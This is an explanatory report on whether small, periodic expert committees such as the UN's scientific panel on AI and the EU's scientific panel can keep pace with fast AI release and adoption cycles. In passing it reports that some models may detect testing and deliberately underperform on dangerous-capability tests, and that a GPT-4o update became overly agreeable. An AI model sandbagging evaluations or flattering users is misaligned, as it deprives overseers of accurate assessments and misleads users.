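# Can small, periodic expert committees keep pace with AI deployment?

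## What expert committees are for, and why speed is in question

A standing expert committee is a lasting group of appointed experts who advise a government, an international body or a company. Most members serve part-time alongside a job at a university, hospital or firm, and meet a few times a year. Between meetings, a permanent staff called the secretariat prepares the committee's meetings, evidence and drafts. A committee's cadence is how often it meets or publishes.

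Governments consult expert committees on almost anything technical. In Britain, these committees cover subjects from food to road safety and building design, according to the government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021). In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and some AI companies have set up their own advisory councils. The United Nations (2026) describes its panel as "designed to move with the technology". The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027. AI companies change their products within weeks, so people ask whether a committee can do its work in time.

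### What the committees do

The best-known expert bodies on AI review a large and often contradictory literature and report what researchers agree on, what they dispute and what nobody has yet measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) covers general-purpose AI in this way and had more than 100 contributing experts. The UN panel has the same task, and its mandate allows it to tell governments what the evidence shows but not which policy to adopt.

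Other committees advise on rules. A ministry that wants to set a safety limit or rewrite a standard asks them what the science supports. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a briefing for the US Congress, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) describe the American version as an exchange of policy ideas between experts and affected parties that ends in recommendations to the government.

Some committees review individual products or applications, as panels of outside doctors do for drug regulators. Under the British code, bodies that advise on particular cases should consider publishing information about a case so that interested parties can comment before anyone decides.

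The committees' remaining job is to warn. A British committee's chair has to alert the sponsoring department to new evidence that is likely to affect current policy, and the committee helps to set its own agenda, so it can raise a danger that officials have not asked about. Warning is the job most sensitive to time, because a synthesis can still be useful if it arrives three months late, but a warning often is not.

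The Covid-19 pandemic, in which speed mattered a great deal, put Britain's advisory system under unusual strain. In its *Submission to the Government Office for Science’s consultation* (2021), the Royal Society, the country's national academy of sciences, called the existing guidance comprehensive but wrote that the role of the secretariat needed "highlighting and bolstering". Its stated aim was to make advice more useful rather than faster. Still, a committee's capacity depends on these permanent staff as well as on how much time its members have.

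### Advising and deciding

A standing expert committee advises others, who make the decisions. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2024) defines an advisory committee as a group that Congress, the President or an agency establishes or uses to obtain advice. This definition also covers temporary task forces but excludes groups made up wholly of federal employees. The function of advisory committees "should be advisory only". Under section 1008, only officials decide what to do about a committee's recommendations, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise.

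Other bodies can look similar to expert committees. A regulator has legal power to make or enforce rules, and can typically fine a company or order a product off the market. An auditor checks an organisation's conduct or records against a standard and reports whether they meet it. A board with binding power makes decisions that take effect without anyone else's approval. Institutional review boards, which vet medical research, are one example. Their members may be part-time experts much like those on an advisory committee, but a study on human subjects cannot start until the board agrees.

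After an advisory committee reports, officials still have to read the advice, weigh it against cost and politics, and act. When a presidential advisory committee submits a public report, the law gives the President a year to send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. Any remedy comes after that reply. A committee can therefore report promptly and see nothing happen, and it would be unfair to blame the committee for that delay.

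A committee has no power to compel, so it depends on people believing it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* traces the authority of such panels to political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Governments grant legitimacy to panels they see as representative and responsive to their priorities, while credibility comes from rigorous method and the freedom to present findings that governments dislike. Both probably take time to establish. Recruiting members from every region takes months, and the British code requires a chair to ensure that the committee considers unorthodox views and fully explores any serious disagreement. A committee that skips these steps will be faster but will lose some of its authority. Most proposals for speeding up committees face this trade-off.

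### Three meanings of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" can mean several different things, and arguments about committees tend to slide between them.

In one sense, a committee keeps pace if it learns of a problem soon after the problem begins. The measure is detection delay, the time from the start of a problem until someone able to report it notices it. British committees should keep potential threats in their field under review, and they may draw on the government's horizon-scanning teams, whose staff look for early signs of change. That suits slow trends, but when a fault appears suddenly in a chatbot, a committee with no live data on the product has to wait for somebody else to notice it.

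Keeping pace can also mean giving advice while it can still change a decision. Advice delay is the time from detection until a committee's advice reaches whoever can act. The acceptable delay varies, because advice must arrive before the decision is final. The British code allows committees that meet infrequently up to three months to agree and publish the minutes of a meeting, but it also provides for faster advice. A chair can release an interim statement shortly after a meeting, a committee can give urgent advice orally and write it up afterwards, and each secretariat should keep a protocol for national emergencies. Such an emergency is a trigger, an event or threshold that makes a body meet or act outside its regular schedule.

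The third meaning is keeping published knowledge current. People go on using a report long after it is published, so it matters how quickly its contents go out of date. Under the British code, a committee should have a way of revisiting old advice when new findings appear, and its reports should indicate, where appropriate, what new information would prompt a review.

A committee can keep pace in one of these senses but not in another, so the later sections test each one separately. For example, a committee might read about a failure in the newspaper the day it happens but need a year to agree on advice. A committee that is never first to notice anything might still publish a reference work that stays sound for several years.

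### The pacing problem

The worry that oversight falls behind technology is older than today's AI. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) uses the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of law and oversight to change more slowly than the technology they are meant to govern. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland gives privacy law as an example. Legislators write rules for a technology as it exists at the time, and the industry then adopts practices the rules don't cover.

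According to Askland's summary of Gary Marchant's chapter, computing power and biological knowledge have grown exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react in recent decades. This is partly because of how legislators draft laws. For example, the US Congress tied requirements for reducing ozone pollution to the ozone standard of the day, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to upgrade that standard periodically. Enforcing the unaltered requirements after an upgrade would make no sense, and anyone who expected the science to advance could have foreseen this.

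Askland also considers the argument for accepting the gap between law and technology. Officials could leave research alone, apart from obvious dangers, and step in when a product is nearly ready for sale. He replies that officials who start that late must learn everything at once, which delays the launch and leaves everyone uncertain. He also points to lock-in, where a technology becomes difficult or impossible to change once other economic and technical systems depend on it, even if a better design was available earlier.

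Marchant's suggested remedies include faster rule-making, sunset clauses (which make a law expire unless legislators renew it), periodic mandatory reviews, and independent institutions that concentrate on a single issue. Periodic review by an expert committee combines the last two. Such a review can help with a statute that nobody has reopened in twenty years, but it is less clear that a yearly review can keep up with something that changes every few weeks. However, a committee can publish advice without passing a law, so it need not be as slow as the legislatures Marchant had in mind.

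### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a harder version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early stages, when society could still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

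Few people use or depend on a new technology, so it is easy to change, but most of its effects appear only when many people use it in earnest. By then companies have invested in it, users have arranged their lives around it, and both will resist changing it.

Faster institutions would, in principle, solve the pacing problem that Marchant describes. They would not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because a committee that meets in the first week of a technology's life has very little evidence to read. If Collingridge is right, meeting more often helps only up to a point.

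*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with some four decades of experience and finds it real but less disabling in practice than its starkest form implies. The article distinguishes understanding a risk from having the means to control it. Where harm travels by familiar physical routes, as with many air pollutants, regulators tend to lag and then catch up. They let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up. In nuclear power and civil aviation, the causes of a disaster are hard to calculate in advance, but control makes up for the missing knowledge because the operators are technically competent, the systems have several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules.

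The difficult cases are less encouraging for AI. Societies have struggled when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm after a product was in wide use, and when the harm depended on how people chose to use a versatile tool. They have also struggled with technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities, and the article puts AI in this group. As with nuclear power, outsiders know whom to inspect, because only a handful of companies build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). But the uses of those models are as scattered as those of any technology among the difficult cases. Societies can lag and then catch up, as in the success stories, only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

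Collingridge did not think his dilemma was hopeless. His answers included keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes, and managing entrenchment. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these answers. Much of what he proposed makes late correction easier, so the acceptable delay for a committee depends partly on other people's choices. If a company can withdraw a feature in an afternoon, advice that comes two months late may still do some good.

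### The evidence dilemma

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make consequential decisions well, but evidence lags behind AI development, and by the time it exists it may be too late to act. UN News (2026), explaining the report to general readers, gave a slightly different version, in which the technology may have moved on by the time there is enough evidence. The panel's wording is close to Collingridge, with knowledge arriving after the chance to act has gone. In the UN News version, there may still be a chance to act, but the evidence describes a system that companies have since replaced. That second problem falls under keeping knowledge current, and it can affect even a committee that reports on schedule.

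The panel attributes the lag mostly to obstacles that even a committee meeting every week would face. Developers see their own systems first, and government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. Models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, so those tests can't distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models may also detect that they are being tested, and could deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous abilities.

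The panel's members know that the problem applies to bodies like their own. One reason they give for creating the panel is that AI development is outpacing earlier expert assessments and regulatory cycles, and they write that any snapshot of the field "requires a commitment to revision". They plan to publish an annual report, with shorter thematic briefs in between as issues arise.

The panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", after listing several technical responses: tests that make models carry out realistic tasks, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and measurement that continues after release. Measurement after release includes continuous monitoring, in which permanent staff or software constantly collect and analyse data on how AI systems behave and are used. It also includes incident reporting, a mandatory or voluntary scheme for notifying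 an authority or database, within a set time, when an AI system has caused harm or broken a limit set for it. The panel's optimism therefore rests largely on work that laboratories, companies and permanent staff would have to do, and the panel can assess the results only after others have produced them.

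## How fast AI products change

Since February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have together released flagship models a median of 17 days apart. A committee also has to follow the changes companies make to their products between releases, how capable the models become, and how many people use them. These changes happen at different rates.

### Flagship releases

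The table below lists the three companies' flagship releases from January 2025 to 5 December 2026. A flagship is a general-purpose model that the company placed at the top of its public range. Point releases count, so GPT-5.1 is separate from GPT-5. Public previews also count, but versions that a company labelled experimental do not. The table also excludes cheaper models, specialised coding models, slower "pro" versions of existing models, and updates, announced or not, to a model that kept its name.

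OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers lists the company's releases by date up to September 2026, and Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) gives the date of the latest. Anthropic's *Release notes* cover most of the Claude launches. The Gemini dates come from Google's notes for developers, the *AI Model Tracker* and *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a launch post by Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu. The remaining dates come from the companies' own launch announcements.

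| Date | Company | Model | Days since the company's previous flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Feb 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – |
| 27 Feb 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | – |
| 4 Apr 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – |
| 16 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 48 |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 87 |
| 5 Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 113 |
| 13 Nov 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 98 |
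| 18 Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 228 |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 111 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 28 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 84 |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| 24 Apr 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 50 |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 |
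| 9 Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 12 |
| 9 Jul 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76 |
| 1 Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 84 |
| 3 Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
| 13 Oct 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 236 |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69 |
| 17 Nov 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 |

The median gap is 75 days for OpenAI, 73 for Anthropic and 228 for Google, though Google's figure is based on only three gaps. These figures exclude two releases that arguably should count. Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) the best model in the world for agents and coding, although it belonged to a cheaper line than Opus. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for complex projects and research, four weeks after Argon. Including both would lower Anthropic's median to about 70 days and Google's to about 160, but the median for the three companies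 together would still be 17 days.

A committee that meets every three months can therefore expect three or four new flagship models between meetings. Thirteen of the models in the table came out in 2026, so an annual report on current models would have missed most of them.

### Changes between releases

The table leaves out cheaper models, although many people use only those. For example, OpenAI did not offer GPT-5.6 Sol to people on its free plan, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Between 1 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released general-purpose models on five dates, but each released a flagship on only two of them.

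Companies also replace a model without changing its name. Developers who request "chat-latest" from OpenAI get whichever model ChatGPT is using at the time, and OpenAI swapped that model four times between late May and early October 2026. Someone who tested "chat-latest" in June and again in September would have tested two different models.

Some updates become public only after they happen. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The release notes have no earlier entry for that version. In January 2026 the company shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning before it answered, deliberately for two settings and by mistake for a third, called Extended. It restored Extended 25 days later and described both changes in a single entry that day. Outsiders can't count updates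 like these reliably, so the table omits them.

A company can also change a product by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 to make it more conversational. Such an edit needs no new training, so a company can make one in an afternoon.

New tools matter more, because they determine what a model can do outside the conversation. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with such tools. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI opened a public test of its Agents API, a service on which other companies build agents. By 29 September those agents could operate a web browser, and by 23 October they could schedule their own follow-up work. A week later, developers could let a model approve or deny the agents' requests for permission. These changes took 50 days, less than the median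 gap between OpenAI's flagships. An expert who assessed the September version would have examined a much more limited product than the one available at the end of October.

Claude changed in similar ways. In July 2026 Anthropic let it send email and edit files through Microsoft 365, where before it could only search and read. Three days later the company rebuilt Claude's memory, the feature that carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. Claude now updates individual entries during a conversation instead of producing a daily summary.

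Safeguards change between releases too. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later and restored it on 1 July. According to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic also revised the model's biology safeguards so that they blocked fewer harmless questions. The answers users can get from a model can change considerably while its underlying abilities stay the same.

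All of this makes test results go out of date sooner. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a bug that had weakened their image understanding. It advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped work too soon. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, those reviews were out of date by the time the public could use the models.

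### Growth in capability

Releases vary in how much they add, so counting them is a poor way to measure capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses task length instead. It times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The United Nations panel cites research showing that this length doubled every four to seven months.

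If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 between annual reports and by about a third between quarterly meetings. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 8 between annual reports and by about two-thirds between quarterly meetings. These figures apply to software tasks with a clear measure of success, and a model that succeeds half the time is still too unreliable for many jobs. The doubling time may also be shortening in some cases, since METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in the period up to October 2025.

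Scores on individual tests can change much faster. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, while frontier models scored under 1%. Willison reported that by early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz also reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

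The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, so the model can build on its earlier work. With GPT-6 Astra, this raised the score by 37 percentage points and cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $19,000. An evaluator using only the standard setup would have badly underestimated the model. The software around a model can also improve months after its release, so capability can rise without a new model.

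AI progress differs widely from task to task, so a committee that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has to specify the task. Claude Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Fable 5.1. In that time, Anthropic's score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete freelance projects, rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. Its score on a test of operating a computer rose only from 83.5% to 89.3%, partly because there was less room for improvement.

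### Evidence against uniform acceleration

The release dates show little sign of a general speed-up. The median gap before an OpenAI flagship release was 73 days in 2025 and 75 days in 2026. Anthropic's fell from 87 days to about 70. Google had its longest gap in 2026, when nearly eight months separated Gemini 3.1 Pro from Gemini 4 Argon. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, noted the long gap at the top of the company's range. The Express Tribune's *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Google first gave the model only to selected cybersecurity partners.

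Google DeepMind also looked for acceleration in its own work and in October 2026 reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

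Google DeepMind's position has since become less clear. In an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Kavukcuoglu, a leader of the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, because progress could stay steady even as AI helped more if other sources of progress were becoming harder to find. But they make it hard to use Google as a clear example of either acceleration or its absence.

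The dispute matters less for committees than it might seem, because even at a steady seven-month doubling time, task length more than triples between annual reports. If growth accelerates, a meeting schedule that seemed reasonable one year would be too slow the next.

### How quickly people adopt new products

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, whereas the internet took about 15 years to reach a billion users after the World Wide Web appeared. By July 2026, over a billion people were using conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations panel. OpenAI alone had more than 800 million weekly users in December 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after ‘code red’ to counter Google competition*. A new feature can therefore reach more people in its first week than most medicines reach in a decade.

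Companies sometimes release features in stages. Anthropic released Claude's memory feature to business teams in September 2025, to individual subscribers in October and November, and to free users in March 2026. The rollout took almost six months, which left some time to find problems while fewer people were using the feature.

Uptake can be much faster when a feature replaces an old one. OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, a model for spoken conversation, in July 2026. By 10 November, nearly everyone who talked to ChatGPT aloud was using it, and use of the voice feature had almost doubled, according to OpenAI's German release notes (*Versionshinweise*). The company planned to switch off the older voice modes on 11 December.

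Retiring a model can force users to switch even if they would rather keep it. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 118 days after releasing it, and existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. Users of GPT-4o got about two weeks' notice before OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. If a committee had begun a four-month study of how people used GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT on the day of its release, it would have finished just after the model was removed.

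### Which rate matters for which risk

The relevant rate for faults in a product's behaviour is how often the product changes between releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and reversed the update four days later because the model had become too agreeable. A committee that met quarterly could not have advised on the reversal in time. But it could have recommended earlier that OpenAI test every update for excessive agreeableness before release, advice that would also have applied to later models.

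Growth in capability matters more for deliberate misuse and loss of control, because these dangers depend on what a model can do. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, and that the company slowed its release to add safety testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic at first restricted its Mythos-class models to a handful of organisations, then released a version with safeguards to the public less than three months later. Restrictions like these give outside experts a chance to advise before the public gets access. Three months is enough time for a committee that can call an extra meeting, but a committee that meets only on a fixed schedule could easily miss it.

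Adoption matters most where harm depends on how many people use a product or how long they use it. If a chatbot with 800 million weekly users seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, it would harm 8,000 people in a week, and a small trial might not detect the problem. Other effects, such as emotional dependence or the loss of skills at work, probably take months or years to appear. A periodic committee has time to study them, but by then many people may already rely on the product, which is the difficulty Collingridge described.

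## How public AI committees are set up and staffed

The UN's scientific panel on AI held more than 60 online meetings in the about three months before its first report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, convened its digital health committee once in 2024 and once in 2025. Public AI committees also differ widely in how many staff they have, whether they pay their members and what they can find out from companies.

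### Seven public bodies compared

Two of the seven bodies below are not, strictly speaking, standing expert committees. The EU's AI Board consists of government officials, and the International AI Safety Report has a team of writers and advisers rather than an appointed committee. Both do similar work to the other five, which rely on them.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the rules for the EU's scientific panel, and the Commission's web pages describe the panel's current members and the Advisory Forum. A dash marks a gap in the comparison.

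| Body | Members | Term | Pay | Secretariat | Meetings | Access to company data or unreleased models | Outputs | Can start work unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 | 3 years | None | 21 named staff from several UN bodies | One in person and over 60 online before the July 2026 report | No right of access | Annual report, thematic briefs | Yes |
| EU scientific panel | 60 | 2 years, renewable | Only for tasks the AI Office requests | AI Office and Joint Research Centre | No fixed number | Through the Commission, if the AI Office agrees | Opinions, recommendations, alerts | Yes |
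| EU Advisory Forum | 174 | 2 years, renewable once | – | European Commission | At least 2 a year | – | Opinions, recommendations | No |
| EU AI Board | One official per member state | 3 years, renewable once | Government salaries | AI Office | About 4 a year | – | Opinions, recommendations | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 contributors | – | – | UK AI Security Institute | – | No right of access | Annual report, shorter updates | Yes |
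| US National AI Advisory Committee | 27 first appointees (2022) | 3 years | None | National Institute of Standards and Technology | – | No right of access | Reports to the President and Congress | Yes |
| FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee | At least 2 voting members | Up to 4 years | – | FDA | One in 2024, one in 2025 | – | Recommendations to the FDA | No |

The EU's scientific panel is the only one of the seven with a formal way to get information that companies have not published. The others rely mainly on published research, what companies volunteer, or material that officials give them.

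### How the UN formed its panel

In September 2024, UN member states agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact. They took another 11 months to settle the terms. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August 2025, gave the panel 40 members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

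The Secretary-General then held an open call for five weeks. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, it drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men in February 2026, and they held their first meeting online on 3 March.

The panel first met 189 days after it was created and published its preliminary report 120 days later, on 1 July. Recruitment and appointment took up about 60% of those 309 days. During the 189 days before the first meeting, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released six flagship models.

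Some of this delay probably improved the panel's standing, because a faster process would have favoured researchers whom UN officials already knew. Even so, the Assembly's vote to appoint the members was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. US opposition matters for access as well as legitimacy, because many frontier model developers are American and the panel cannot make them share anything.

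### How the panel wrote its first report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. They explained its working methods to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

The panel split into seven working groups, on subjects such as AI science, the economy, security, and human rights. Members ranked the groups and joined the one where they thought they could contribute most. In each group, a volunteer kept the work on schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole panel. Any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings.

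In April the members met in person for three days in Madrid, where they settled the report's structure and created a smaller editorial group to make urgent decisions and catch tasks that nobody had taken on. The editorial group included at least one volunteer from each working group and met weekly. Bengio said most members had two or three meetings a week.

The United Nations counts over 60 virtual meetings in all. Seven working groups meeting every week would have held 63 meetings in nine weeks, so either some groups met less often or the count omits some meetings.

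The panel met much more often than a few times a year. Its members were unpaid, as the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes membership as "a non-remunerated position". The panel's first months show that part-time experts can work quickly when they have a deadline and believe in the task. It's less clear that 40 people with other jobs will accept two or three meetings a week for three years.

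Even at that pace, the panel had too little time for a full assessment. Bengio told the Assembly that the co-chairs knew from the start that the first report could not be comprehensive, so the panel called it preliminary.

### What consensus costs

Members draft the report collectively. Any of them can challenge the wording, add evidence or put on record that they cannot support a statement, which Ressa said is partly why drafting takes so long. The main difficulty, she said, was getting 40 people with strong opinions to agree on precise statements. She found national differences a smaller problem, because scientists from rival countries agreed on most issues surprisingly easily.

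Ressa also told governments that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She acknowledged that a group this large builds agreement "toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

Consensus is reasonable for a reference work, but it's awkward for a panel that the UN also describes as an early-warning system. The first signs of a new danger are usually few and disputed, so a consensus process is especially likely to soften or postpone them. The panel's mandate to synthesise existing research has a similar effect.

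The panel has ways to limit the delay that consensus can cause. Its report reflects broad agreement, and no member has to endorse every point, so one objector cannot stop publication. Governments do not approve the text, whereas in the climate and biodiversity panels that served as models, they review drafts and approve the summaries. The panel's report is annual, while a full assessment takes six to seven years for climate and three for biodiversity, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

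Thematic briefs come out even faster, with less scientific review. The panel released its first on 21 September 2026, in an unedited advance version, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). A second, on what countries need to benefit from AI, was out by 20 November, when the UN Innovation Network (UNIN) listed it as *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Publishing two briefs within five months of the main report is respectable for unpaid authors, although the lighter review may partly explain the speed.

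### The UN panel's staff and money

The preliminary report names 21 people in the secretariat. One coordinates it, with support from three others. Two handle fundraising and logistics, three handle communications, and nine are rapporteurs on loan from bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. Only three are assigned to help with editing and drafting, about one for every 13 committee members.

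Those three answer to the panel on the content and language of what it writes, and to the United Nations University on administrative matters. This unusual arrangement is meant to keep UN officials from steering the science. The rest of the secretariat has no say over the findings either, and the UN does not review them.

The list is less impressive than it looks because it does not show how much time each of the 21 people gives, and many of them have other duties in their home organisations. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates" and to draw on staff from across the UN system. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres promised the members the UN's full support and said the ITU and UNESCO would help staff the secretariat.

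The staff are spread across agencies partly for political reasons. Member states did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat alone, according to a negotiator for the developing countries writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. UN agencies compete for mandates and a shrinking pool of donations, and some lobby governments to favour them. Spreading the staff limits any one agency's influence but probably makes the staff harder to coordinate.

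The rest of the money comes from voluntary contributions. The report acknowledges that the panel could not have done its job without support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. In his briefing, Bengio asked governments to pay for more meetings like the one in Madrid, which he considered crucial to finishing on time. A panel funded this way cannot be sure how many staff or meetings it will have next year, so it would struggle to promise a faster schedule.

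### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides for a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025, closed them on 14 September, and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Recruiting the panel took 350 days, almost half as long as the members' two-year term, and the three companies released 12 flagship models in that time.

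The delay did less damage than it appears from these figures, because the Commission appointed the panel two months before it began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. Recruitment should also be easier in future, because the Commission can renew members' terms and replace those who leave from its reserve list of suitable applicants.

The panel is 50% larger than the UN's, but it normally assigns very few members to each task. After consulting the panel's chair, the Commission may appoint one member as rapporteur, to lead the task, and two as contributors. They cannot delegate their responsibilities. The secretariat, which the Commission's AI Office and Joint Research Centre run together, checks for conflicts of interest, monitors procedure and handles requests for help from national authorities. Its listed duties do not include research or drafting.

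Members are paid when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested. They may also act on their own initiative, including by sending the AI Office a formal warning, but the regulation provides no pay for that. Paying only for requested work seems ill-suited to a body that is supposed to notice things officials have missed. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked members to attend meetings systematically and help prepare for them, but did not specify how many hours this would take.

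The rules include one time-saving measure, a silence procedure in which a proposal normally passes unless a member objects by a deadline. This lets members make decisions without waiting for a meeting.

### Access to company information

The EU panel can request information that a company has not published. A rapporteur must first explain why the panel needs it and get support from at least a third of the members (20 people). The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It can refuse, for example if it foresees a risk to data security. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request to the company, and only the rapporteur and contributors on that task see the reply.

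The Commission can also appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf. Together, these powers are stronger than those of any other committee in the table. They are better suited to an investigation lasting months than to a sudden product fault, because each step adds time and the AI Office can stop the process.

A committee can also learn about companies by having their employees as members. By the Council on Foreign Relations' count, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology firm. They presumably know more than outsiders about how these firms build and test AI, though they may not be free to share it. During the negotiations, governments worried about the industry's influence on the panel. The EU bars from its panel anyone who works for or has a contract with a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. This makes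 the formal route to company data more important.

### The Advisory Forum and the AI Board

The Advisory Forum gives the Commission and the AI Board a wider range of views. Its 174 members come from companies, universities and civil society, and the Commission chose them from more than 700 applications. The Commission announced their appointment on the same day as the scientific panel's, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The forum meets in full and in smaller subgroups, and it gives opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them. It can therefore help them learn how a proposed rule would affect people, but it is poorly placed to warn them about problems they haven't asked about.

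The AI Board brings together officials from the EU member states. It held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026 and expects to hold the next in early March, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep releasing flagship models at their average rate for 2026, they will release about four between the two meetings.

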